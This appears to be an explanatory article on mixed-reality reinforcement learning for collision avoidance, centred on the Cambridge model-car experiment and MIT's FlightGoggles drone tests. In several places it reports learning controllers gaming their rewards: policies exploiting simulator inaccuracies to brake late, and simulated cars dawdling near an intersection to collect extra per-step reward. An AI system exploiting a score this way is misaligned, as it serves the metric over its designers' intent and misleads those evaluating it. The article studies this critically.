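# Training robots and vehicles in mixed reality: learning to avoid collisions from virtual crashes

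## Why a learning robot needs failures, and how virtual objects can supply them

Mixed-reality training teaches a robot or vehicle to avoid collisions. The physical machine moves through an empty room, track or test ground, while a computer simulates the cars, people and obstacles around it. The computer tracks the machine's movements and calculates when it would have hit something. A virtual crash lowers a score, and the learning software adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise that score. Researchers have tried this, or parts of it, on miniature cars, drones and full-size cars.

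### Learning from rewards and penalties

The robot learns through reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a loop between an agent (here the robot's controller) and an environment (everything else). The agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then returns a new observation. A reward function assigns a number to each step, with negative numbers acting as penalties.

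Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Vehicle Mixed Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving*, give a driving example small enough to write down. Their vehicle is a model car about 30 cm long on a three-lane circuit. Its observation contains its own speed, the speed it should keep, the number of lanes on either side and whether it is in the middle of a lane change. For up to six nearby vehicles it also contains the distance, direction, relative speed and lane. The car can speed up, hold its speed or slow down, and at the same time move left, move right or stay in its lane, which makes nine possible actions. The reward at each step is:

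reward = −c₀ × |speed − target speed| − max(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ is a penalty for being close to another vehicle in the same lane. It equals c₁ × L − d, or zero if that is negative, where L is the length of a car and d is the distance to the nearest vehicle in that lane. The term p₂ does the same for the nearest vehicle in any lane, using the spacing between lanes instead of the car's length. The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ set how much each part counts. If c₁ is 2 and the car is 32 cm long, the penalty begins at 64 cm and reaches 14 at 50 cm. The formula has no separate term for a crash, which is the point where the distance reaches zero.

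Training maximises more than the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Mitchell and colleagues set it to 0.9. A penalty of 10 then counts for about 3.5 now if it is ten steps ahead, and about 1.2 if it is twenty steps ahead. As a rule of thumb, Murphy equates a factor of 0.95, at a tenth of a second per step, with looking about two seconds ahead. This horizon matters for collision avoidance because a car has to start braking well before it gets close to anything. If the horizon is much shorter than the braking time, the coming penalty counts for almost nothing when braking would still help.

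This arithmetic works only if the software has recorded the penalty at least once. The software estimates returns from the rewards in its data, and if no recorded run came near another car, the data contains nothing to distinguish a safe approach from a fatal one. A neural network will still output an estimate for the fatal approach, but that estimate is a guess.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, measured how much recorded failures help a robot learn. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross cluttered rooms using 200,000 recorded samples, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision. A policy trained only on the successes collided in 12.3% of test runs. Adding the collisions reduced this to 10.9%, but only when they were used to lower the estimated value of dangerous situations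 while the policy still copied actions from successful runs. Training on both kinds of data without distinguishing them raised the rate to 14.8%, since a recording of a crash also contains the actions that led to it. The improvement of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 1.6 to 2.7 points. The results on physical robots are encouraging but cover only four courses, one of them with a four-legged robot. The policy that had used failures got through these courses, while the others hit things or got stuck.

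It also helps to practise the moments just before a failure. *SEA-Nav* (2026) trains four-legged robots to move through tight spaces, and after a simulated crash it puts the robot back to about two seconds before the impact. This rewind, which is impossible with a physical robot, lets the policy retry the hard part without walking the whole route again.

### Why neither the road nor the simulator is enough

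A learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which early in training means nearly all of them. In one common method, which Murphy describes, the robot usually takes the action that currently looks best but takes a random one with some small probability. If that probability is 10% and a car makes ten decisions a second, it acts randomly about once a second. On a motorway, that could mean changing into an occupied lane. The other nine decisions are hardly safer at the start, because they rest on estimates the car has not yet learned to make accurately.

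The robot also needs a lot of practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, puts it at millions of interactions. At ten decisions a second, a million interactions take about 28 hours of continuous driving. A laboratory could find that much time, but the crashes would make the training impractical.

So most of this training happens in simulation, where crashes do no physical damage. Modern software can simulate thousands of robots at once, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). The drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated environment and the physical one. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference between the return a policy earns in simulation and the return it earns in the physical world. The performance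 gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy copes with the differences.

A simulated vehicle can differ from a real one in several ways. Friction varies with the surface, and a battery delivers less voltage as it drains or when the motor draws a lot of current. Real motors lag, but simulators usually treat them as responding at once, and manufacturers add hidden filters between the command and the wheels. Messages arrive late or get lost. Sensor noise depends on temperature, motion and the surface in view, while many simulators add the same simple random error everywhere. People are especially hard to model, and simulators tend to reduce them to figures with preset movements and a few basic reactions.

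Training can make these errors worse because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. For example, if tyres grip slightly better in the simulator than on the road, the policy can learn to brake late without being penalised in training. A physical car running that policy could then hit the car in front.

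Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the vehicle's friction and delays and copying them into the simulator, or by varying such quantities at random during training so that the policy doesn't come to depend on any one value. Mixed reality addresses one part of the problem differently, by using the physical vehicle instead of a model of it.

### What mixed reality is

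The term "mixed reality" is older than its use in robot learning and originally covered almost any merging of physical and virtual worlds. In 2015 Hönig, Milanes and colleagues, in *Mixed Reality for Robotics*, narrowed it to systems that combine physical objects in at least one physical environment with virtual objects in at least one virtual environment, run interactively in real time, and map the positions of physical and virtual objects onto each other. They also wanted the physical and virtual objects to affect each other. Drawing a virtual traffic cone over a video for a human viewer would not be enough, because the robot would drive on as if the cone were not there.

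Hönig and colleagues used mixed reality to move one demonstration from simulation to a physical trial in stages. Two wheeled robots had to push a box, guided by the camera of a small drone overhead. The researchers first ran everything in simulation. They then flew a physical drone with a simulated camera, which added real wind and flight behaviour. Next, physical wheeled robots pushed a virtual box, and finally they pushed a physical one, which exerted real forces on them. If the system fails at one stage, the cause is probably whatever the experimenters have just made physical.

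A second demonstration showed the reality gap. Six physical drones and four simulated ones flew side by side on the same kind of task, and the simulated ones kept much closer to their planned paths. The physical ones had to deal with air currents and delays in their radio link.

For training, the system repeats a short cycle. In the version that Mitchell and colleagues built, it goes like this:

1. Cameras around the track measure the physical car's pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces. Six cameras did this, and the system passed on the pose 50 times a second.
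2. The simulation moves the car's digital twin, a virtual copy, to the same pose.
3. The simulation moves the virtual traffic. The other cars follow fixed driving rules, and they brake for the twin or change lanes around it as they would for any other car.
4. The simulation checks for overlap. Every vehicle has an invisible box of about its own size, and when the twin's box overlaps another, that counts as a collision.
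5. The simulation computes the reward and passes it to the learning program together with the new observation.
6. The policy picks an action, and the simulation sends the physical car a steering angle and a speed. The car responds with whatever lag and slip it has, and the cameras measure the result.

At fifty measurements a second, the system updates the car's pose every 20 milliseconds. A model car at 1 metre per second moves 2 cm in that time, which hardly matters, but a full-size car at 72 km/h moves 40 cm, and any delay in the radio link adds to the error. Training with a physical car also runs only as fast as the car drives. Mitchell and colleagues could train at least ten times faster on many simulated tracks in parallel than on one, but they lost that advantage once they added a physical car.

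In this cycle, the car's "virtual counterpart" could mean either its digital twin or the virtual traffic around it. The digital twin is a copy that follows the physical car's movements and has no physics of its own. Virtual traffic is everything the car has to avoid, and it has no physical counterpart. Some laboratories have both kinds of vehicle in one scene. In *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026), for instance, miniature physical cars share a road layout with virtual cars that people steer from a driving simulator. The distinction matters for judging results because an accurate twin is not evidence that the virtual traffic behaves like real traffic.

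In a virtual crash, the physical car drives straight through the place where the other car is supposed to be because, as Hönig and colleagues note, a virtual object exerts no force on a physical robot. The policy can therefore learn to avoid a collision but not what happens after one. Hönig and colleagues also note that the system has to know where the robot is at all times, and that a virtual camera may lack the distortion and lighting problems of a physical one. They write that success in mixed reality does not guarantee that a system will work in the physical world.

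### Measuring a near-collision

An overlap test detects only whether a collision has occurred, but much of what a driver needs to learn from happens before one. A near-collision is an approach so close, in distance or in time, that a small further error would have caused a crash. Road-safety researchers have long counted such events because crashes are too rare to study quickly. They call an approach a conflict if it would probably end in a collision unless someone took evasive action. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong cite estimates of roughly one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts at an urban intersection in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*. A learner that could use only actual crashes would therefore miss nearly all of the relevant experience.

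The usual measure of danger is time to collision, the time left before two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and course. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed it. For one car behind another, *hia-gat* (2026) divides the gap between the bumpers by the closing speed, and only while the gap is shrinking.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 24 metres behind one travelling at 12. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the car behind waits 1.5 seconds before braking, the gap shrinks to 12 metres and the time to collision to 1.5 seconds. Steady braking of about 1.3 metres per second squared would have been enough to avoid a collision at the start, but after the delay the car must brake twice as hard.

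Whether this counts as a near-collision depends on the cut-off, which is a convention. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) treats anything under 4 seconds as a concern, so the encounter would qualify from the beginning. An early Swedish method that Davis and colleagues describe set the cut-off for serious conflicts at 1.5 seconds, measured when a driver starts to take evasive action. Counts of near-collisions from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same cut-off.

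Time to collision is also an incomplete measure of danger. If a car closes on a stationary one at 20 metres per second, a time to collision of 1.5 seconds requires an emergency stop, braking at about 6.7 metres per second squared. The same 1.5 seconds in the example above required only 2.7. And if a car follows 5 metres behind another at the same speed, its time to collision is undefined, although it would hit the car in front if that one braked hard. A penalty based on distance, like the one in the model-car example, does account for such tailgating. *HERMES* (2026), on predicting conflicts at intersections, finds that the evidence increasingly favours combining several measures, and cites a result that time to collision becomes less reliable beyond about two seconds.

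### Training and testing

Experimenters can use the same apparatus for training and testing. In training, each reward changes the policy, so a virtual crash can alter how the car drives later. In testing, the policy stays fixed and the experimenters only record how often it fails. Such a test can show that a finished controller stops in time with its actual brakes, but not that virtual crashes taught the controller anything. The car industry's term for running a real vehicle inside a simulated scene, "vehicle-in-the-loop", covers both training and testing.

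The demonstrations by Hönig and colleagues were all tests, whereas Mitchell and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, used virtual collisions to train the policy of a physical car. Even if a policy trained this way succeeds against virtual cars, it must still transfer to physical obstacles.

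## The Cambridge experiment: a miniature car that learned from virtual collisions

In 2019 Rupert Mitchell, Jenny Fletcher, Jacopo Panerati and Amanda Prorok put a physical model car on a track with sixteen virtual vehicles and let it learn from hitting them. They presented a short version of the work at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2020. They call their system the first of its kind and knew of hardly any earlier attempts to combine mixed reality with reinforcement learning. The one they describe involved a robot that learned in simulation to reach for and grasp objects, whereas the Cambridge car kept learning while it drove.

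The miniature car had to hold a set speed in traffic on a three-lane road with obstacles. This takes frequent lane changes, and a car that is still learning hits another car when it changes lanes at the wrong moment.

### The car and the track

The car was a DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale model from Amazon. Balaji, Mallya and colleagues (2019) present it in *DeepRacer* as a platform for learning to drive from a single camera. They trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on the physical car without further tuning. The Cambridge group instead continued training on the physical car, and their policy used input from the tracking cameras and the simulation rather than the car's own camera.

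The track fitted into an area of 3.5 by 2.2 metres. It had three lanes, each 30 cm wide, and a lap was about 16.4 metres, or roughly fifty car lengths. The physical car shared the track with sixteen virtual vehicles, of which twelve moved and four stood still as obstacles. Each of the seventeen vehicles therefore had a little under 3 metres of lane on average, about nine car lengths.

For each run, or "scenario", the simulation randomly chose the obstacles' positions and the cars' starting positions and target speeds. It left enough space between obstacles for cars to get through, but put at least one in every lane, so no car could complete a lap without changing lanes. The shape of the track never changed, but the policy could not succeed by memorising where the obstacles were because their positions differed between runs.

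Mitchell and colleagues say they made the traffic virtual because repeated collisions would damage physical cars. A shortage of cars was probably not the main reason, since the same laboratory already had a physical fleet. *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019) describes sixteen cars at 1:24 scale, built for about $76 each and run on a two-lane miniature freeway.

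A bystander would have seen one small car weaving around an empty track. The researchers filmed the experiment with a fixed camera and drew the virtual vehicles into the footage afterwards, colouring a vehicle red whenever it collided.

### Virtual drivers that follow rules

The twelve moving virtual cars followed two standard formulas from traffic research, one for speed and one for lane changes, and did not learn.

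The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, sets the speed. It comes from *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a paper on freeway traffic. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give it in this form:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would have on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* has three parts: the minimum distance s₀ between cars standing in a queue, a distance that grows with speed to maintain a time gap T, and an extra distance when the car is closing in on a slower one. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate.

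On an empty road, the last term in the brackets is close to zero, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks below s\*, that term grows with the square of the ratio and the car brakes.

For a normal driver of a full-size car, Kesting and colleagues suggest a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a queue distance of 2 metres, an acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared, comfortable braking of 2 metres per second squared and a free speed of 120 km/h. A car 32 cm long needs smaller distances. If a full-size car with these settings travels at 20 metres per second behind one travelling at 12, the desired gap s\* is about 80 metres. If the actual gap is 60 metres, the car brakes gently, at about 1.3 metres per second squared. If the gap is only 24 metres, the formula gives about 14, which is harder than an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. This is about ten times the braking needed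 to avoid the collision, because the formula also includes the braking needed to restore a comfortable distance.

The second formula, MOBIL, handles lane changes. It uses IDM to calculate the acceleration a car would have in its present lane and in the lane next to it, then weighs any gain from changing lanes against the disadvantage for other drivers. As a safety rule, the car may change lanes only if the car behind it in the new lane would not have to brake harder than about 4 metres per second squared.

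With these rules, the virtual cars rarely cause crashes. Kesting and colleagues say that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who are programmed to avoid collisions, and that the collisions that still occur in such simulations have no explanatory or predictive value. Nearly every collision in the Cambridge experiment therefore resulted from the car's own choices. This made the penalties easier to learn from, because the car could have prevented most of them, but it also gave the car little practice with the mistakes that human drivers often make.

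The rules also prevent some crashes that the learner's mistakes would otherwise cause. If the learner cuts in just ahead of a virtual car, that car can brake harder than any physical car could, unless the simulation limits its braking, and so may avoid a crash. The manoeuvre still lowers the learner's reward, which depends on how close other vehicles are, including those behind it.

### What the car learned and what the researchers fixed

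Mitchell and colleagues divided the driving into two levels. At the lower level, a conventional controller kept the car on the curve of its lane and regulated its speed. The learned policy, at the higher level, chose whether to change lanes and whether to speed up or slow down, but did not learn to steer.

This division makes the learning problem much smaller. A policy that had to learn to steer would spend its first hours leaving the track, and the few runs available with a physical car would go on lane-keeping. But the car could only do what the lower level offered. For example, it could not swerve half a lane around an obstacle and back.

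The policy received noise-free data on nearby vehicles. The simulation calculated distances and speeds from its stored positions, so the data was never affected by a blurred image or a car hidden behind another one.

The number of nearby vehicles changes, but a neural network normally needs an input of fixed size. To handle this, the network runs each vehicle's data through the same small set of layers, which produces a short list of numbers for each vehicle. It then keeps only the highest value at each position across these lists. The resulting list has the same length for one vehicle as for six, and the order of the vehicles makes no difference. The network combines this list with the car's own state and outputs two sets of probabilities, one for the three speed options and one for the three lane options.

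### A penalty that starts before the crash

The car loses reward for missing the target speed and for coming close to another vehicle. The closeness penalty is the larger of p₁, for the nearest vehicle ahead or behind in the car's own lane (at distance d₁), and p₂, for the nearest vehicle in any lane (at distance d₂).

p₁ = max(0, c₁L − d₁)

p₂ = max(0, c₂λ − d₂)

L is the car's length (32 cm), and λ is the lane spacing (30 cm). The same-lane penalty p₁ discourages tailgating, and p₂ discourages lane changes that would make the car hit something beside it.

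The researchers list 0.833 for c₁ and 2.81 for c₂, but these values appear to be swapped. As listed, the same-lane penalty would begin at 27 cm and the any-lane penalty at 84 cm. The same-lane penalty would then never have an effect, because the nearest vehicle in any lane is at least as close as the nearest one in the car's own lane. The formula makes sense with the values exchanged, since the same-lane penalty then begins at 2.81 × 32, or about 90 cm, and the any-lane penalty at 0.833 × 30, or about 25 cm. A car driving alongside in the next lane is 30 cm away, so it triggers no penalty until one of the two moves over.

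The following values are based on that swapped reading, with distances in centimetres between the centres of the vehicles. Two cars in line then touch when their centres are 32 cm apart.

| Situation | p₁ (own lane) | p₂ (any lane) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead at 120 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car ahead at 70 cm | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Car ahead at 40 cm | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Car ahead at 32 cm (contact) | 58 | 0 | 58 |
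| Car alongside in the next lane, at 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same car after drifting to 20 cm | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty starts when the gap between the bumpers falls to 58 cm and rises by one point for each centimetre closer. It keeps rising at the same rate after contact, with no extra penalty for the collision itself. The policy therefore learns mostly from near-collisions. Even a policy that has never hit anything can learn from its own record that 70 cm is better than 40 cm.

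In *A Scalable and Parallelizable Digital Twin Framework for Sustainable Sim2Real Transition*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024) subtracted one point when a small simulated racing car hit the track's edge or its opponent, but nothing for a narrow miss. For about the first 200,000 steps, the cars tried aggressive manoeuvres that mostly ended in collisions, even though the researchers had also given them recorded laps to imitate. This suggests how much a learner may crash when only collisions are penalised, and 200,000 steps would be a lot of driving for a physical car. Racing is a different task, though, so the result doesn't prove that cars learn faster with a graded penalty.

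Starting the penalty before contact also helps with a weakness in the training settings. The discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to penalties more than about ten steps ahead. If the policy made 50 decisions a second, matching the tracking system, ten steps would last only a fifth of a second, so a penalty given only at contact would influence braking too late to be of much use. Because the penalty starts more than half a metre before contact, the car begins to lose points while it can still brake.

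Leaving out a crash term also means that a fast crash incurs a smaller penalty than a slow one. If the car drives straight through a virtual obstacle, the penalty rises from zero to 90 as their centres meet, then falls back to zero on the far side. The total depends on how long the passage takes, so a car going twice as fast collects half the penalty. This could not happen with a physical obstacle, because the impact would stop the car. The policy didn't end up exploiting this flaw, probably because changing lanes in good time incurs no penalty at all. A fixed penalty for each collision would have removed the incentive to crash faster.

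### Training first in simulation, then on the track

The learning method belongs to a family called actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates the return the car can expect from its present situation. After the car has acted, the software compares the return it actually collected with the critic's estimate:

advantage = return − estimate

If the critic estimates a return of −50 as the car approaches an obstacle, and the car brakes and gets −20, the advantage is +30. The software then makes braking more likely in similar situations. If the return were −80 instead, the software would make braking less likely. The critic also adjusts its estimates towards the actual returns.

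Mitchell and colleagues used two critics and updated the actor with the more optimistic estimate, the one closer to zero, since all rewards were zero or negative. They calculated returns over stretches of up to 128 steps of recorded driving and used the critics' estimates only for what came after. These estimates hardly matter for the early steps of a full stretch, because the discount factor of 0.9 raised to the power of 128 is about 1 in 700,000. The policy therefore learned mainly from penalties the car had actually received.

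One lucky or unlucky stretch of driving could still change the policy too much. The researchers limited this with clipping, which compares an action's new probability with its probability under a reference policy and ignores any benefit from changing it by more than 10%. If the reference policy brakes in 20% of cases, raising this above 22% brings no further benefit in that update. The reference policy was a slowly changing copy of the main policy, and each update mixed 70% of its old values with 30% of the main policy's latest ones.

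The first stage of training took place entirely in simulation. Many copies of the software drove on many virtual tracks at once and sent their results to a single process that updated the policy. The researchers deliberately ended this stage while the policy still chose its actions with a good deal of randomness, so that it could learn more quickly what had changed on the physical car. A policy that has settled on what works best in the simulator may keep repeating it on the car.

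In the second stage, the policy drove the physical car. The researchers could no longer run copies in parallel, so they recorded much longer stretches of driving and used only a few for each update. Each stretch began from a different random arrangement of traffic and obstacles, so that an update would not depend on a single layout.

### Fewer collisions after a few runs

The researchers tracked collisions per minute during the second stage, averaged over a sliding window of 8,000 frames, where a frame is one observation followed by one action. The collision rate fell at first, rose around frame 20,000 and again around frame 30,000, then fell more steadily from about frame 35,000. The average reward followed nearly the opposite pattern.

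The two bad spells are separate setbacks, because they are 10,000 frames apart and the averaging window is narrower than that. The researchers attribute the early ups and downs, up to frame 25,000, to their own settings. They had chosen learning rates that change the policy aggressively, and they think the car at first sped up too readily to collect reward. They offer no such explanation for the second spell.

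All of this may have taken just under twelve minutes of driving, the length of 35,000 frames at 50 frames a second. This fits the researchers' statement that collisions fell significantly after only a few runs, since the runs they plot last about two minutes each.

The researchers then compared the policies from before and after the second stage on a set of randomly arranged scenarios. After training on the physical car, the distribution of collisions per scenario, plotted from 0 to 20, shifted clearly towards fewer collisions and became narrower, so the car was more consistent as well as better on average. The reward also rose. The researchers show these results only as plots, without averages. The scale for the number of scenarios goes up to about ten, so the test probably involved some tens of runs.

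In one pair of runs, the car collided with nearly every obstacle on its way round before the second stage and hit almost nothing afterwards.

### Why the car crashed so often at first

The policy performed poorly at first on the track, even though it had already trained in simulation. The researchers suggest that the physical car responded more slowly than the simulated one, which made it harder to stop or get out of the way in time.

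A small delay is enough to do this. If the car is travelling at 1 metre per second and starts braking a fifth of a second later than the simulated car would, it covers an extra 20 cm, about a third of the distance between the point where the penalty starts and the point of contact. If its policy learned in simulation to brake at the last safe moment, the car will hit the obstacle.

Later work makes this explanation more plausible. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes mismatches between simple training models and real vehicle dynamics as a common reason why policies do worse on physical vehicles. In its method, the policy keeps controlling a simple virtual vehicle, and a separate controller speeds up, slows down and steers the real car to follow it. The policy therefore needs no further learning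 on the road, whereas the Cambridge policy had to adapt to the real car. However, the method works only as long as the real car can follow the virtual one.

Still, the Cambridge explanation is a hypothesis. Building the measured delay into the simulator would test it. If the policy then crashed in simulation about as often as on the track, the delay would be the likely cause. Another possible cause is the randomness that the researchers deliberately left in the policy, because a car that picks some lane changes by chance will hit things even if it responds instantly.

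### A cautious car that held up the traffic

The trained car also drove more slowly. The plot of its run after training shows some virtual cars overtaking it where there was a long gap between obstacles. Others piled up behind it in tighter places, such as where it slowly approached two obstacles close together. Congestion was worst between about 50 and 80 seconds into the run. The virtual cars contributed to the congestion because their rules made them leave the trained car room to accelerate instead of overtaking it, and the trained car did not accelerate.

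Mitchell and colleagues argue that this caution was worth it in terms of reward. The average reward rose, so the car must have lost fewer points by driving below the target speed than it saved by keeping its distance. They think the physical car needed more room because it was less predictable than the simulated one. That seems right, since a driver who doesn't know exactly when the brakes will take effect is wise to slow down earlier.

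The car was too cautious only for the traffic behind it, which the reward hardly took into account. The reward had no term for the speed of the other cars. It reflected the traffic behind only indirectly, because a virtual car that follows too closely triggers the same-lane penalty, just as one in front does. The learner can escape that penalty by speeding up only if nothing is close ahead. How slowly the car drives depends on c₀, the weight on speed, and a higher c₀ would have produced a faster car that took more risks. By setting c₀, the researchers chose a balance between safety and speed, whether or not they saw it that way.

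Samak and colleagues also saw cars learn to dawdle when they trained four simulated model cars to cross an intersection together. They rewarded each car at every step for being near its goal. Between about 700,000 and 750,000 training steps, the cars began taking around 700 steps to cross instead of 600, apparently because each extra step near the goal earned a little more reward. The habit later disappeared, as waiting in the intersection also made collisions and lane violations more likely.

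Slow driving makes collision counts harder to interpret. A car at half the speed passes about half as many fixed obstacles per minute, so its collisions per minute would drop by about half even if it hadn't learned to avoid them. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a paper on moving driving policies from simulation to real cars, reports that one policy's collision rate fell sharply, to between about 0.31 and 0.48, when its training switched from a perfect bird's-eye view of the road to a degraded one. The policy had started to drive far more conservatively and covered much shorter distances.

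In the Cambridge experiment, the trained car's slowness can explain only part of the improvement. A car that was just slower would still have hit nearly every obstacle it came to, only later. The plotted run shows the trained car passing its obstacles with almost no collisions, so it must have learned to go around them. Collisions per lap would have been a better measure than collisions per minute, because a car can't lower its collisions per lap just by covering less distance.

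### How much of this came from mixed reality?

The researchers tested the policy before and after its training on the physical car, but they did not make the obvious comparison with the same starting policy trained for the same number of extra frames in simulation and then tested on the physical car. They acknowledge that they cannot say whether more simulation would have helped or hurt.

This matters because the starting policy was deliberately left unfinished. It still acted partly at random, and any further training that penalised collisions would probably have made it less random. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more training, and the rest from learning how the physical car behaves, which only mixed reality makes possible. The published results do not separate the two effects.

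There is also only one training curve, and reinforcement learning often gives quite different results when researchers repeat it with different random numbers. This curve had two setbacks before it improved, and the experiment would have looked like a failure if it had ended at frame 30,000. Five repetitions would have shown whether the improvement after frame 35,000 was typical, and with one car on one track, they might have taken only an afternoon or two.

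The experiment by Samak and colleagues partly provides the missing comparison. They trained their policies only in simulation, then tested them in mixed reality, with one physical model car in an open space and the other cars in the virtual scene. For the intersection, they compared three versions of the training. The first kept the simulated physics fixed. The second varied it a little, for instance by changing the friction coefficient by up to 0.1 and adding communication delays of up to 10 milliseconds. The third doubled these variations.

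| Training in simulation | Success rate at the intersection | Difference between simulated and physical results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | Above 45% on average | 9.4% |
| Small variations | Up to 80% | 4.1% |
| Large variations | Up to 40% | 33.9% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 16 simulated and 16 physical runs. They suggest that a well-chosen amount of variation in the simulator can prepare a policy for much of what it will encounter on a physical car, without any training on one. But the researchers have to choose the amount, and when they doubled it, the policy did worse than with no variation. Training on the physical car avoids this guesswork because the policy learns with the car's actual friction and delays. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the Cambridge task, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

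Both experiments depend on knowing where the car is. Samak and colleagues call this a bottleneck in their system, since position errors or communication delays can make a policy take the right action at the wrong time. In Cambridge, cameras around the track provided the position. No road has such cameras along its whole length, so a car there has to find other vehicles with its own sensors. Mitchell and colleagues left onboard sensing to future work.

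Finally, the car never had to avoid anything physical, since all sixteen vehicles around it were virtual in both training and tests. It might well have avoided a second DeepRacer. The tracking system could already tell several cars apart by their reflective markers, and the simulation would have passed the second car's position to the policy in the same form as a virtual car's. But the second car would have moved less neatly, with the same lag that had caused problems for the first, and it could not have braked as hard as the IDM formula allows.

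## Drones that practise on virtual obstacles

In 2018, a year before the Cambridge experiment, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) flew a drone through a virtual window and a physical one. Sertac Karaman, whose group did the work, wanted an autonomous drone that could beat the best human pilots at drone racing, in which people steer small drones through windows, doors and other obstacles at high speed. Practising with physical obstacles meant hanging up nets and repairing or replacing drones after crashes, so the group built FlightGoggles, a system in which the obstacles are virtual.

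### An empty hall and a virtual living room

The drone flew in an empty hall the size of a gymnasium. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position and the direction it faced. A computer rendered the view from the matching point in a virtual room and sent the picture to the drone. The drone's onboard computer used the picture to estimate how the drone was moving, then adjusted the motors. The cycle repeated from the drone's new position. According to MIT News' *Researchers develop virtual-reality testing ground for drones*, the drone could process about 90 pictures a second. At 2.3 metres per second, its speed in the window test, it moved about 2.6 cm between pictures.

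The Cambridge car received exact distances to the vehicles around it, but the MIT drone had to work from images, as a vehicle outside a laboratory would. To make the images realistic, Guerra, Tal and colleagues (2019) photographed physical objects from many angles and turned the photographs into 84 three-dimensional models for *FlightGoggles*. The virtual camera's images are still cleaner than a physical camera's, with no lens distortion by default, although users can add distortion, motion blur and dirt on the lens.

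The program that renders the pictures also detects virtual crashes, with the same kind of overlap test as in Cambridge.

### Real air and virtual walls

Walls are easy to simulate and expensive to hit. Air is hard to simulate, but flying through it does no damage. FlightGoggles therefore simulates the walls and leaves the air real, and this matters more the faster a drone flies. In the simplified flight model that Guerra and colleagues use for fully simulated drones, air resistance grows with the square of the speed:

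drag = k × speed²

FlightGoggles also supplied the images for a collection of flight recordings in *Photorealistic sensor simulation for perception-driven robotics using virtual reality* (Guerra, 2019), with speeds of up to 13.8 metres per second. That is six times the speed of the window test, so the drag is 36 times as large. The constant k depends on the drone, and if it is slightly wrong, the resulting error in the drag is also 36 times as large.

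The motors add another error. A rotor doesn't reach a new speed at once, and the model treats the delay like this:

rate of change of rotor speed = (commanded speed − actual speed) / τ

After a time τ, the rotor has made about 63% of the change. Guerra and colleagues represent turbulence and propeller vibration as random forces, because an accurate calculation would require modelling the flow of air around the propellers and the body. Vibration also disturbs the drone's motion sensors. Many drones estimate their position by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with readings from an accelerometer and a gyroscope. In the hall, the drone's sensors vibrate as they would anywhere else, so researchers don't have to model the vibration.

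Virtual obstacles can also be people. Guerra and colleagues flew a drone in one room and placed a person in a motion-capture suit in another, then showed both in the same virtual scene. The drone's virtual camera showed the person moving in real time. Unlike the Cambridge traffic, which followed formulas, the virtual person moved like a real one. The person in the suit could also react to the drone through virtual-reality goggles, without risk of injury.

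### The window test

The virtual window was in a virtual living room and was about twice the drone's size, so a drone flying through the centre had about half its own width to spare on each side.

MIT News writes that the drone learned to fly through the window, but the researchers tuned its navigation algorithm while it flew rather than using reinforcement learning. There was no reward function to penalize a virtual crash, but an engineer who saw one could adjust the software before the next attempt. Guerra and colleagues describe the purpose as developing visual-inertial odometry, so the main question was whether the drone could estimate its position well enough to get through the window. Conventional methods were still normal for fast drones at the time. In a 2019 simulated racing contest that used FlightGoggles, only one of the top 20 teams relied on a single learned system to turn sensor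 readings into commands.

For the physical test, the team put up a window in the hall and switched on the drone's own camera. The figures for flights, passes and failures in this table come from MIT News, and the other two rows are derived from them.

| | Virtual window | Physical window |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 | 8 |
| Successful passes | 361 | 119 |
| Failures | 3 virtual crashes | 6 crashes or human interventions |
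| Failure rate | 3 of 364, or 0.8% | 6 of 125, or 4.8% |
| Attempts per flight | about 36 | about 16 |

"It does the same thing in reality," Karaman said. The drone got through the physical window about 95% of the time, which is impressive for such a narrow gap, but it failed nearly six times as often as it did with the virtual one. In a race with 50 windows, a drone with the virtual window's failure rate of 0.8% would have about a one in three chance of hitting at least one. At the physical window's rate of 4.8%, the chance would be about nine in ten.

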